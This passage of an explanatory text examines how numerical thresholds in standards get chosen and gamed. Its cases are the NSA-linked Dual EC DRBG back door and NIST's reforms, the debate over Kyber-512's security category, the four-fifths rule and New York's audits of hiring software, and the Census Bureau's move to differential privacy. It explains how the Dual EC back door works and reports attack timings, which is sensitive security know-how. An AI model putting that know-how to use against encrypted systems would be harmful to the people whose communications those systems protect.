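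Earlier designs of this type discarded between a third and a half of the bits. If Dual EC had discarded 128 bits, the typical variation would have been one part in 2^64, too small to detect. The back door would also have been useless, because the holder of d would have had 2^128 possibilities to try instead of 65,536. But NIST published a standard that discarded 16 bits.

### How it became a standard

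The work began in 1998 in X9, an American standards committee for the banking industry. Its drafts were not public, so academics could rarely comment on them. By 2003 the project had become mainly a US government effort. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who edited the standards, traces the two points "ultimately" to the algorithm's designers at the NSA.

The NSA helps to protect American communications, and US law requires NIST to consult it. But the NSA also intercepts foreign communications, which is easier when encryption is weak. NIST had no elliptic-curve specialists on its staff. In a draft of the banking standard, Kelsey marked a passage about Dual EC as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from others, including "one of the NSA guys".

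In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the committee, where Q had come from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public counterpart of a random private key. That private key is the number that opens the back door. Johnson added that someone could generate Q another way, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

By January 2005, two employees of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had described the back door and ways to prevent it in a patent application. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the problem with the banking committee the same year. According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification.

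As a compromise, NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points. But NIST recommended against doing so, and its certification rules accepted only the published points. A company that generated its own points to protect itself from the back door would therefore have lost the certificate it needed to sell to the government. As far as NIST knows, nobody ever used the appendix.

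Dual EC had also become part of an international standard. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a nearly finished draft without it, which 19 of the 24 voting countries approved. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the same points. ISO published its standard in 2005.

In August 2007 Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, showed at a conference that whoever had generated the points could have a back door. The security writer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

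Most cryptographers then assumed that Dual EC was no longer in use. But NIST had certified more than 50 products that included it, and RSA Security, a major vendor, had made it the default generator in its BSAFE software library. In September 2013 newspapers reported on an NSA programme to weaken encryption, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Within days, NIST told everyone to stop using Dual EC. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA 10 million dollars in a deal that made Dual EC the default. NIST removed the algorithm from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and, according to the timeline in *Dual EC DRBG*, from the final version in June 2015.

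### What the documents prove about intent

The documents show that the NSA supplied the algorithm and its points and opposed a safer way of generating Q. They also show that it ran a programme to "influence policies, standards" and put vulnerabilities into commercial encryption. The New York Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in a 2006 NIST standard.

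Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept d, which is still not public. The agency could in principle have generated the points from a random number and then destroyed that number. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had simply wanted the generator for its own use and had not expected anyone else to choose anything so slow. He also said he had challenged critics to generate their own points and carry out the attack in practice, and that none had.

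By then, Bernstein and colleagues report, a team that included them had replaced the points in several software libraries with points whose d it knew, and had then attacked secure web connections. With one version of BSAFE, a cluster of 16 processors recovered the generator's state in about two and a half seconds. Another version revealed only 28 consecutive bytes of output, which left 32 bits to guess, and the attack took up to 64 minutes. An attacker can also record a connection and decrypt it years later.

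Bernstein and colleagues also consider a March 2007 change suspicious. The 2006 version let programs mix extra data into the state, which often stopped the attack. The revised version updated the state once more after each request, which made the attack work again. The official reason was to protect earlier output if someone stole the current state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done that without helping an attacker.

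*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes an assessment by Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed NIST's records. He considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, and believed that NIST had acted in good faith. The inference about the NSA is strong because so many separate decisions helped an attacker, but it is unproven. The case against approving the algorithm does not depend on that inference, since NIST knew in 2005 that users would have to trust the NSA not to have kept one number.

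In the earlier speed camera example, drivers gamed a rule the town had already written by braking for the camera. If the NSA kept d, it gamed the definition while people were still writing it. Companies that followed the standard exactly then received certificates for insecure products.

### NIST's account and its reforms

NIST staff had left Dual EC largely unchanged because the Department of Defense was already using it and because they considered a back door unlikely. They later told the review panel that they had asked whether they thought there was a back door, when they should have asked whether a standard should contain any algorithm in which one was possible.

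In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey lists several causes of the flawed Dual EC standard. NIST relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, the editing committee ignored or played down outside criticism, and record-keeping was poor. One committee member also championed Dual EC, and the committee wanted existing products to comply with the standard. Felten added that such committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal if one member is determined to have it and it seems harmless to the others.

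The reforms dealt with most of these problems. NIST now requires its standards to name all their authors, including those from the NSA, whom it had sometimes thanked only in the acknowledgements. NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on drafts unless the law forbade it, to review its standards regularly, and to let people appeal if it broke its own procedures. It spent another $6 million on cryptographic work and began to revise its agreement with the NSA. It also said it would hold open competitions where experts had not yet agreed on the best method. NIST finalized these procedures in 2016 and committed to reviewing them every five years.

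Kelsey doubted that procedures would stop another Dual EC and thought NIST needed a different culture and more cryptographers of its own. Kelsey also thought NIST had to assume that well-funded attackers might join its committees.

### Who chooses the constants

Technical safeguards can reduce the need for trust. Dual EC needs two points with no known relation, and almost any pair will do. NIST could have put a public string of text through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody can reverse, and used the result as the x coordinate of Q. Anyone could have repeated the calculation, and nobody would have known d. Felten suggested doing this in a public ceremony.

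Hashing does not rule out a hidden weakness if one party can choose the input. The NSA also generated the 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. It derived ten of them from seeds it chose, and NIST has verified that each of those ten follows from its seed. But if the NSA knew of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds and submitted one that produced a weak curve. NIST could not tell the review panel how many seeds the NSA had tried. There is no evidence that such a weakness exists, and nobody has published an attack on the curves.

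Letting each company choose its own points could still have left a back door, because a dishonest vendor or employee could have kept d. Felten preferred a design that removed the back door no matter who chose the points. If Dual EC had put its output through a one-way function, an attacker could not have recovered sQ, and knowing d would have been useless.

This solution does not work for most numbers in regulation. Neither a speed limit nor the epsilon that a statistical agency uses to limit disclosure can come from a hash of a public text. The size of the number determines how much protection people get, so someone has to choose it and defend the choice.

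### Security categories for post-quantum encryption

In 2016 NIST opened a public competition for encryption that would withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the public-key methods then in use. It defined five categories of strength by comparison with methods people already trusted. For category 1, every attack must need computing resources "comparable to or greater than" those needed to find a key of AES-128, a widely used cipher, by trying possible keys. Categories 3 and 5 use AES-192 and AES-256 in the same way.

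AES-128 has 2^128 possible keys. Testing one takes about 2^15 elementary operations on bits, so searching them all takes about 2^143 operations. Cryptographers usually compare the exponents and call each increase of one a "bit" of security, because it doubles the attacker's work. An attack that takes 2^137 operations is six bits below one that takes 2^143, so it requires 1/64 of the work.

The definition covers every attack, including those nobody has invented, and no one knows how to prove that a practical encryption method meets it. NIST therefore has to estimate the computing resources that the best known attack needs. NIST also decides which measures of those resources count, because a method has to meet its category by every measure that NIST considers potentially relevant to practical security.

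### Does Kyber-512 meet category 1?

NIST chose Kyber, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key. Kyber hides the secret in a system of equations with small deliberate errors, and the best known attacks look for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. It comes in three sizes, and the smallest, Kyber-512, was meant for category 1. The designers built Kyber from blocks of 256, so the next size up is Kyber-768, and they could not make Kyber-512 just 10 per cent stronger.

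The Kyber team estimated in 2021 that an attack on Kyber-512 would take 2^151 operations, eight bits above the threshold. The uncertainty was about 16 bits in either direction, so the true figure could have been as low as 2^135. In April 2022 a group called MATZOV reported an improved attack and estimated that it would take 2^137 operations, which is below the threshold.

NIST decided to keep Kyber-512 anyway. In *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* (Moody, 2022), the agency conceded that Kyber-512 might fall a few bits short if only operations were counted. But the attack also needs an enormous amount of memory, and fetching data from it takes time and energy that the operation count ignores. Searching for an AES key, which sets the threshold, needs almost no memory, so accounting for memory raises Kyber-512's score and leaves the threshold unchanged. *GAUGE* (2026), a later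 framework for comparing such ways of measuring attack difficulty, uses this property of AES to check its calculations.

*Structure of memory access in sieving*, a mailing-list post by a cryptanalyst, estimates that one part of an attack on Kyber-512 would take 2^133 operations with 2^97 bits of memory, enough to fill about 20 quadrillion one-terabyte drives. The cryptanalyst denied that this made Kyber-512 weaker than AES-128.

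A week after the announcement, Ray Perlner of NIST explained the reasoning in the same discussion. Kyber-512 needed only six more bits to reach the threshold. The teams behind two rival methods, NTRU and NTRU Prime, had published estimates suggesting that memory would add roughly 20 to 40 bits. Even if the uncertainties took away another 16 bits, Kyber-512 would need 22, only slightly more than the lower estimate. About five bits of the new attack's improvement also came from faster arithmetic, which would not help an attacker who spent most of the time waiting for memory. Perlner concluded that "a lot of things would have to go wrong simultaneously".

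NIST limited its claim to known attacks. It thought better memory hardware or better ways of organising the data would probably not be enough to bring Kyber-512 below category 1, but it made no such prediction about fundamentally better attacks.

### Bernstein's objection and NIST's reply

In October 2023, Daniel Bernstein, who co-wrote the Dual EC history, accused NIST of a basic arithmetic error. He had also helped design NTRU Prime, which had lost to Kyber, so he had both a stake in the outcome and expert knowledge of the estimate NIST was using.

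Bernstein (2023), in *Re: Kyber security level?*, started from the Kyber team's simplest estimate, which puts the number of repeated steps in the attack at 2^118. The full count is 2^151 operations, or 2^33 times as many. If each step therefore takes 2^33 arithmetic operations, and memory access adds the equivalent of about 2^36 more by NTRU Prime's method, then each step takes about 2^36.2 operations in total and the whole attack about 2^154. In Bernstein's view, NIST had instead multiplied the full 2^151 by the work of memory access. With NIST's figure of 40 bits (a factor of 2^40), that would give 2^191.

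Perlner answered that the two numbers were not comparable. Part of the 33-bit difference comes from refinements that make the attack repeat its search more often or on a larger scale, and every additional search has to use the memory too. The estimate of 2^151 includes these refinements. Without them, counting memory raises the estimate from 2^118 to 2^154, an increase of 36 bits, which is close to the 40 that NIST had mentioned. Perlner also said that NIST was not claiming 2^191 as Kyber-512's actual strength.

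The disagreement is over how many of the 33 bits represent extra repetition and how many represent extra arithmetic within each step. If all 33 are arithmetic, Bernstein's 2^154 is about right. If 13 are repetition and 20 are arithmetic, the total is 2^(118 + 13 + 36), or 2^167. Perlner said NIST had not done a full analysis. Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer who called Bernstein's accusation "categorically incorrect", had not seen a detailed calculation either.

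| How one counts the cost of breaking Kyber-512 | Operations | Compared with 2^143 |
|---|---|---|
| Kyber team's 2021 estimate, memory free | 2^151 | 8 bits above |
| The same, with the least favourable assumptions | 2^135 | 8 bits below |
| MATZOV attack of 2022, memory free | 2^137 | 6 bits below |
| MATZOV attack, 20 to 40 bits added for memory | 2^157 to 2^177 | 14 to 34 bits above |
| Bernstein's estimate for older attacks, with memory | 2^154 | 11 bits above |

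Bernstein's own figure is also above the threshold, but it applies to attacks from 2020. Subtracting the 14 bits that MATZOV claimed to have gained would reduce it to 2^140, just below the threshold, while subtracting only the nine bits that did not come from faster arithmetic would leave it at 2^145, just above. NIST's critics therefore had good reason to call the margin uncertain, although Peikert and Perlner gave a sensible reason for multiplying at least some of the costs.

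Bernstein asked where the NTRU Prime team had written what NIST attributed to it. Perlner quoted a passage from the team's submission, which says that memory multiplies the real difficulty of such attacks by 2^(0.1037β), plus terms of unspecified size, where β measures the size of the lattice problem. *Quantum-Resistant Quantum Teleportation* (2026) gives β as 406 for Kyber-512, which makes the factor about 2^42. The two sides disagreed about the unspecified terms, so the formula did not settle the matter. NIST then said it would take no further part in the discussion.

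Several participants thought the exact number hardly mattered. John Mattsson of Ericsson called it "practically completely irrelevant" whether Kyber-512 was slightly above or below AES-128. Bitcoin mining worldwide performed roughly 2^111 bit operations in 2022, so an attack requiring 2^137 would take about 67 million times as many, even without counting memory. Kyber-512's 800-byte public key leaves more room for other data in a single internet packet than Kyber-768's 1,184-byte key. Mattsson suggested that NIST could correct its estimates, or even change the definition of category 1, as long as it kept Kyber-512.

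That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it would reverse the procedure. NIST had announced a threshold before the competition so that it could judge the entries by it. If NIST changed the threshold or the unit to fit an entry it had already chosen, users would learn less from the category. *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, an earlier objection by Bernstein, made a similar complaint about the Kyber team, which had reported a gain of six bits in one of its security estimates. Bernstein attributed the gain to "a change of the metric".

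The argument over Kyber-512 took place in public, with published attacks and a named official defending NIST's position, and anyone with the expertise could redo the calculation. In the Dual EC case, even an expert outsider could not have found out whether the NSA had kept the secret number d. The two sides still disagreed about Kyber-512, but because the debate was public, users could see the uncertainty and choose a larger size. NIST itself recommended Kyber-768 as the default.

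### FIPS 203 and the attacks since

NIST published the final standard, FIPS 203, in August 2024 and renamed Kyber as ML-KEM. The standard contains all three sizes, in categories 1, 3 and 5 (*NoMod*, 2025). Kyber-512 became ML-KEM-512 and stayed in category 1.

The disagreement about memory continued in May 2024, when Bernstein (2024) pointed to a new version of the lattice attack and claimed that it made the overhead of memory access "practically disappear". If the claim were correct, it would remove the main reason for placing Kyber-512 in category 1. NIST did not change the category when it published the standard three months later.

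Whether ML-KEM-512 passes a test can still depend on the model used to estimate how much computation an attack needs. *Quantum-Resistant Quantum Teleportation* examines whether ML-KEM-512 is strong enough for one application. At one assumed attacker speed, it passes against an attacker with an ordinary computer but fails if a quantum computer speeds up the search. The results for the two larger ML-KEM sizes depend less on the choice of model.

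AI systems have since begun to find attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke a small test version of HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, in under four hours on a 96-core server. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the model also made an existing attack on a shortened AES-128, with seven of the usual ten rounds, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still impractical and does not affect the full cipher. If someone found a way to recover a full AES-128 key 200 to 800 times faster than by searching for it, the threshold for category 1 would fall by eight to ten bits. ML-KEM-512 would then meet its category more easily without being any stronger, because NIST defined the category by the difficulty of finding an AES-128 key.

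On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, with results found by an internal Claude model. One paper describes a new quantum attack on problems related to ML-KEM and to ML-DSA, NIST's companion standard for signatures. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three support the security of lattice encryption.

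The new attack is theoretically important because the number of operations it needs grows much more slowly than exponentially as the degree n, one measure of the size of the lattice problem, increases. But ML-KEM fixes n at 256, and slow growth does not by itself make an attack practical at that size. *Claude нашёл квантовый алгоритм против задач, на которых держатся стандарты ML-KEM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that even 2^1000 operations would not be enough to break the smallest keys, compared with the category 1 threshold of 2^143. *KI und Kryptografie* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a review group of 21 cryptographers also concluded that neither standard was broken.

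By early December 2026, NIST had not changed any ML-KEM parameter in response to these results. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found further weaknesses in cryptography. The companies say these weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. However, BagheeraAltered (*AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, 2026) notes that they have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, so outside cryptographers cannot yet check the claim as they checked the lattice papers.

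## The four-fifths rule and New York City's audits of hiring software

The four-fifths rule, the best-known number in US employment law, takes only division to apply, whereas judging a cryptographic standard takes a specialist. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court extended it to "disparate impact", in which a requirement that looks neutral screens out one group more than another and has too little to do with the job. The power company had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. The Court did not say how large the difference between groups had to be.

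### The 80 per cent threshold

Four federal agencies supplied a number in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. An employer first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get the job, and then divides it by the rate of the most successful group:

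impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

According to the EEOC (2024), the agencies "generally" regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths (80 per cent) of the highest group's rate, and generally do not if it is above that threshold. If a company hires 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.70 and the company has to explain the difference, but the ratio alone does not mean that it has broken the law. The company can defend its hiring procedure by validating it, which means showing with data that the procedure predicts or measures job performance.

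According to Dan Biddle, an industrial psychologist, a panel advising California in the early 1970s chose the rule's 80 per cent threshold as a compromise between members who wanted 70 per cent and members who wanted 90.

### Small employers, large employers and chance

Suppose an employer hires 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men. The ratio of the hiring rates is 0.67, well below the threshold of 0.8. But if the employer had chosen the ten hires at random, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 66 per cent of the time. Hiring one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.83. A large company that hires 4,900 of 10,000 women and 6,000 of 10,000 men has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, although chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 1,100 jobs.

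Statisticians separate these cases by dividing the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The formula gives the gap between the two rates in standard deviations. In 1977 the Supreme Court suggested in *Castaneda v. Partida*, a jury-selection case, that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation, and it soon applied the idea to the hiring of teachers. Lower courts have often used two as a rough threshold, because chance alone produces a larger gap only about 5 per cent of the time.

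| Women hired | Men hired | Impact ratio | Standard deviations | Below four-fifths? | Above two standard deviations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 4,900 of 10,000 | 6,000 of 10,000 | 0.82 | 15.6 | No | Yes |
| 49,500 of 100,000 | 50,000 of 100,000 | 0.99 | 2.2 | No | Yes |

The last row shows a weakness of the significance test. With enough applicants, even a gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant. The guidelines try to use both the four-fifths rule and statistical significance. A gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". A gap that fails the rule may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. But the guidelines do not define "practical", so a judge has to decide what it means.

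That gap in the text mattered in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about testing police officers' hair for drugs. About 1.3 per cent of the tests on Black officers came back positive, against 0.3 per cent for white officers. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99. A federal appeals court nevertheless held that the officers had shown a disparate impact, and it refused to require them to show a violation of the four-fifths rule as well. Black officers were more than four times as likely as white officers to fail, so the result of applying the rule depends on whether one counts passes or failures.

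Whether an employer meets the four-fifths rule also depends on which step is measured. Under the guidelines, agencies look first at the "bottom line", meaning the whole selection process, and usually don't examine the parts if the whole has no adverse impact. Connecticut relied on this in *Connecticut v. Teal*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1982. In that case, 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 per cent of the Black candidates and 14 per cent of the white ones. The Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test sue. Whether Connecticut had corrected a bad test or gamed the ratio depends on whether Title VII protects groups or individuals, and the majority thought it mainly protected individuals.

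### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 uses the ratio from the four-fifths rule but not its threshold. The city enacted the law in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores CVs or video interviews. An employer may use such a tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool.

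For software that selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates the impact ratio the same way as under the federal guidelines. Much hiring software gives scores instead, so the city's rules define a second version of the ratio. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for everyone in the sample, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio for women is 0.67.

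The median is a convenient cut-off, but hardly any employer hires the top half of its applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is then 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, 8 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women get an interview. The ratio of those two rates, which is the one that matters to applicants, is 0.25.

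Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data if they give a reason and still publish the group's size and rate. This is meant to keep out unreliable figures, but reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not on their share of the data. An auditor with 100,000 records may drop a group of 1,900 people, enough for a good estimate, while an auditor with 200 records has to include a group of six. A few chance results can then give that small group the highest rate, by which every other group's rate is divided.

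The auditor has other choices too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law does not prohibit excluding certain periods from the historical data, as long as the published summary discloses the exclusion, and that the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

No ratio counts as failing. The city's guidance states that employers need take no particular action on the results, so a company with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing it, and a company with a ratio of 0.95 breaks the law by forgetting to. Publication can still hurt, because a ratio under 0.8 is ready-made evidence for a Title VII lawsuit. An employer that expects a bad number therefore has good reason to find that the law does not apply to it. (Legislators who want independent audits of frontier AI developers will also have to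 decide what a bad result should lead to.)

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The study does not show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law, because Local Law 144 covers software only if the employer uses its output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrow that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

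A company might give the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 40 per cent and the CV 20 per cent. Because the score weighs no more than the interview, the company needs no audit, even if the software decides in practice which of two similar candidates gets the job. A company can also tell its recruiters to treat the score as one consideration among many. Only the company could find out whether they do, and it decides for itself whether it is covered. If an employer has no audit on its website, an outsider cannot tell whether it uses no such software, uses it in a way that falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law.

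The same discretion makes the good ratios hard to interpret. Perhaps most hiring software passes, or perhaps employers whose software did badly stopped using it, changed its official role or disclosed nothing. Either way, they had little need to manipulate the ratio itself, since no ratio was illegal. The export rule on AI chips had a similar weakness in its exemption for chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres, though the government could at least check how those chips were advertised.

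Official enforcement has done little to distinguish employers that lawfully publish no audit from those that are breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide for employers, reports the same figures. So some employers were probably breaking the law, in addition to those that had used its definitions to fall outside it.

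The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants can hardly fill that gap with complaints, because they often don't know that software has screened them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Handling complaints better and reading audits more closely would catch employers who neglect their duties under the law, but the definition would have to change for the law to cover the company with the 40 per cent score.

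### Why no formula can settle what is fair

Even an audit that covered every employer would measure only one kind of fairness. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that several appealing fairness criteria cannot all be met at once when groups have different base rates. In hiring, a group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would do the job well.

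Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 in group A and 200 in group B are suitable. In both groups, the software finds 80 per cent of the suitable people, and 80 per cent of the people it picks are suitable. It therefore picks 500 people in group A, of whom 400 are suitable, and 200 in group B, of whom 160 are suitable. It wrongly accepts 100 of the 500 unsuitable people in group A, or 20 per cent, but only 40 of the 800 in group B, or 5 per cent.

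Different software would not avoid this, because the quantities are tied together:

false acceptance rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

Here b is the base rate, v is the share of selected people who are suitable, and t is the share of suitable people who are selected. If v and t are the same for both groups but b differs, the false acceptance rates must also differ, unless the software never accepts an unsuitable person or never accepts a suitable one.

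The impact ratio also conflicts with these measures. Group B's selection rate is 20 per cent and group A's is 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.4. To raise the ratio to 0.8 without selecting fewer people from group A, the software would have to select 40 per cent of group B, or 400 people. Only 200 people in group B are suitable, so at least half of those selected from it would be unsuitable.

Employers can use mathematics to calculate the drawbacks of each choice, but someone with authority has to decide which applicants should bear them. Title VII partly settles this. A difference in selection rates opens the inquiry, an employer can justify the difference by showing that the selection method is linked to job performance, and since 1991 the statute has barred employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes. New York's audit uses only selection or scoring rates and needs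 no data on who would have done the job well, so it cannot detect whether the software makes more errors for one group than another. Adding such data would raise a further problem, because employers often measure good performance by supervisors' ratings, which can also be biased.

### The rules in 2026

Federal policy has since turned against disparate impact liability itself. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, aims to eliminate it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC stopped investigations based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the agency's only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

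On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), objects to what the guidelines require of an employer after an adverse impact is found, but doesn't challenge the 80 per cent figure. The employer must validate its procedure, and the guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The office argued that such burdens push employers to hire by race to avoid an adverse impact in the first place. It would presume that tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related, and would impose liability only where the circumstances suggest intentional discrimination.

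The worry about incentives has some basis. An employer can get the same increase in its ratio by finding a better test or by choosing people by race. The office's example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the office's remedy, a presumption in the employer's favour, goes much further than correcting a badly chosen number. In 1991 Congress wrote into Title VII that the employer must demonstrate that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", and a court may doubt that the presumption fits those words. Crowell & Moring note that the office's opinion does not have the force of law and that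 employers can still be liable.

Federal agencies have treated the guidelines differently. On 24 June, two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office extended their record-keeping requirements unchanged until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, then removed the guidelines from its own regulations in a rule dated 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). By October the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but the EEOC has said other agencies could keep applying the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

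Local Law 144 has its own definition of the impact ratio, so it does not depend on the federal guidelines. But its list of groups comes from the EEO-1 report, a form on which larger employers report the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC. The EEOC has proposed to revoke that reporting requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. If the EEOC revokes it, New York City may have to write its own list of the groups an auditor must compare.

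## The 2020 US census: how a confidentiality law became differential privacy

Unlike the federal hiring guidelines, which gave employers a ratio to calculate, Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census, sets no numerical test for confidentiality. Section 9, as OpenJurist reproduces it, forbids officials to make "any publication whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" under the title "can be identified". Officials who break this rule risk fines and prison, but the statute does not specify how confident an outsider may become about someone's answers, or how much the outsider may already know about that person.

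These questions are hard to avoid because the Census Bureau publishes so much. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, told a federal court in *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021) that the 2010 census had produced more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people, nearly 500 per person. Many described a single census block, the smallest area the Bureau uses. In North Dakota, about 40 per cent of blocks contained only one household.

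### Suppression and swapping

In 1970 the Bureau withheld tables that covered fewer than five households. Users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau came to think that withholding tables did not protect people well enough. From 1990 it published more detail but swapped some households' records between places.

In the 2000 and 2010 censuses, every household that answered the questions had some chance of being swapped, and households that stood out in small blocks had a higher chance. The Bureau exchanged each selected household's record with that of a nearby household that had the same number of people and the same number of adults. If a block had a single Korean family of four, the tables might show that family in another block a few miles away and put a different family of four in its place. The swaps did not change any block's total population or voting-age population.

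The Bureau had no formal measure of how much protection swapping gave. It also kept the share of swapped households secret, because publishing it would have helped an attacker, so researchers could not allow for the errors swapping caused. The Bureau could test the method by trying to break it, but as Abowd pointed out, such a test gives a best-case estimate of the risk. A later attacker may have better data or faster computers, and an agency cannot recall tables it has published.

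The Bureau's researchers then simulated an attack that rebuilt individual records from the 2010 census tables, and the Bureau concluded that its swapping method was no longer adequate. It considered heavier swapping, a return to suppression, and differential privacy. In May 2017 its Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, made up of senior career officials, decided to develop and test differential privacy for the 2020 census.

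### Defining differential privacy

The idea behind differential privacy is easiest to see in randomised response, a survey method from 1965. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person privately spins a spinner that lands on "truth" with probability 3/4 and "opposite" with probability 1/4, then answers accordingly. An evader therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else does so with probability 1/4.

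A "yes" is three times as likely from an evader as from a non-evader. If the researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a person has evaded tax, the odds are 1 to 9. A "yes" triples them to 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance. The researcher can still estimate the share of evaders in the group. If that share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 400 "yes" answers out of 1,000 suggest that p is about 30 per cent.

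Differential privacy puts a limit on that ratio. Let M be a randomised procedure for producing statistics, and let x and x′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter epsilon (ε) if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E)

In the tax survey, the largest ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If ε were zero, a person's answers would have no effect on the probability of any result, so the statistics would be useless. As ε grows, the results can depend more on one person's answers.

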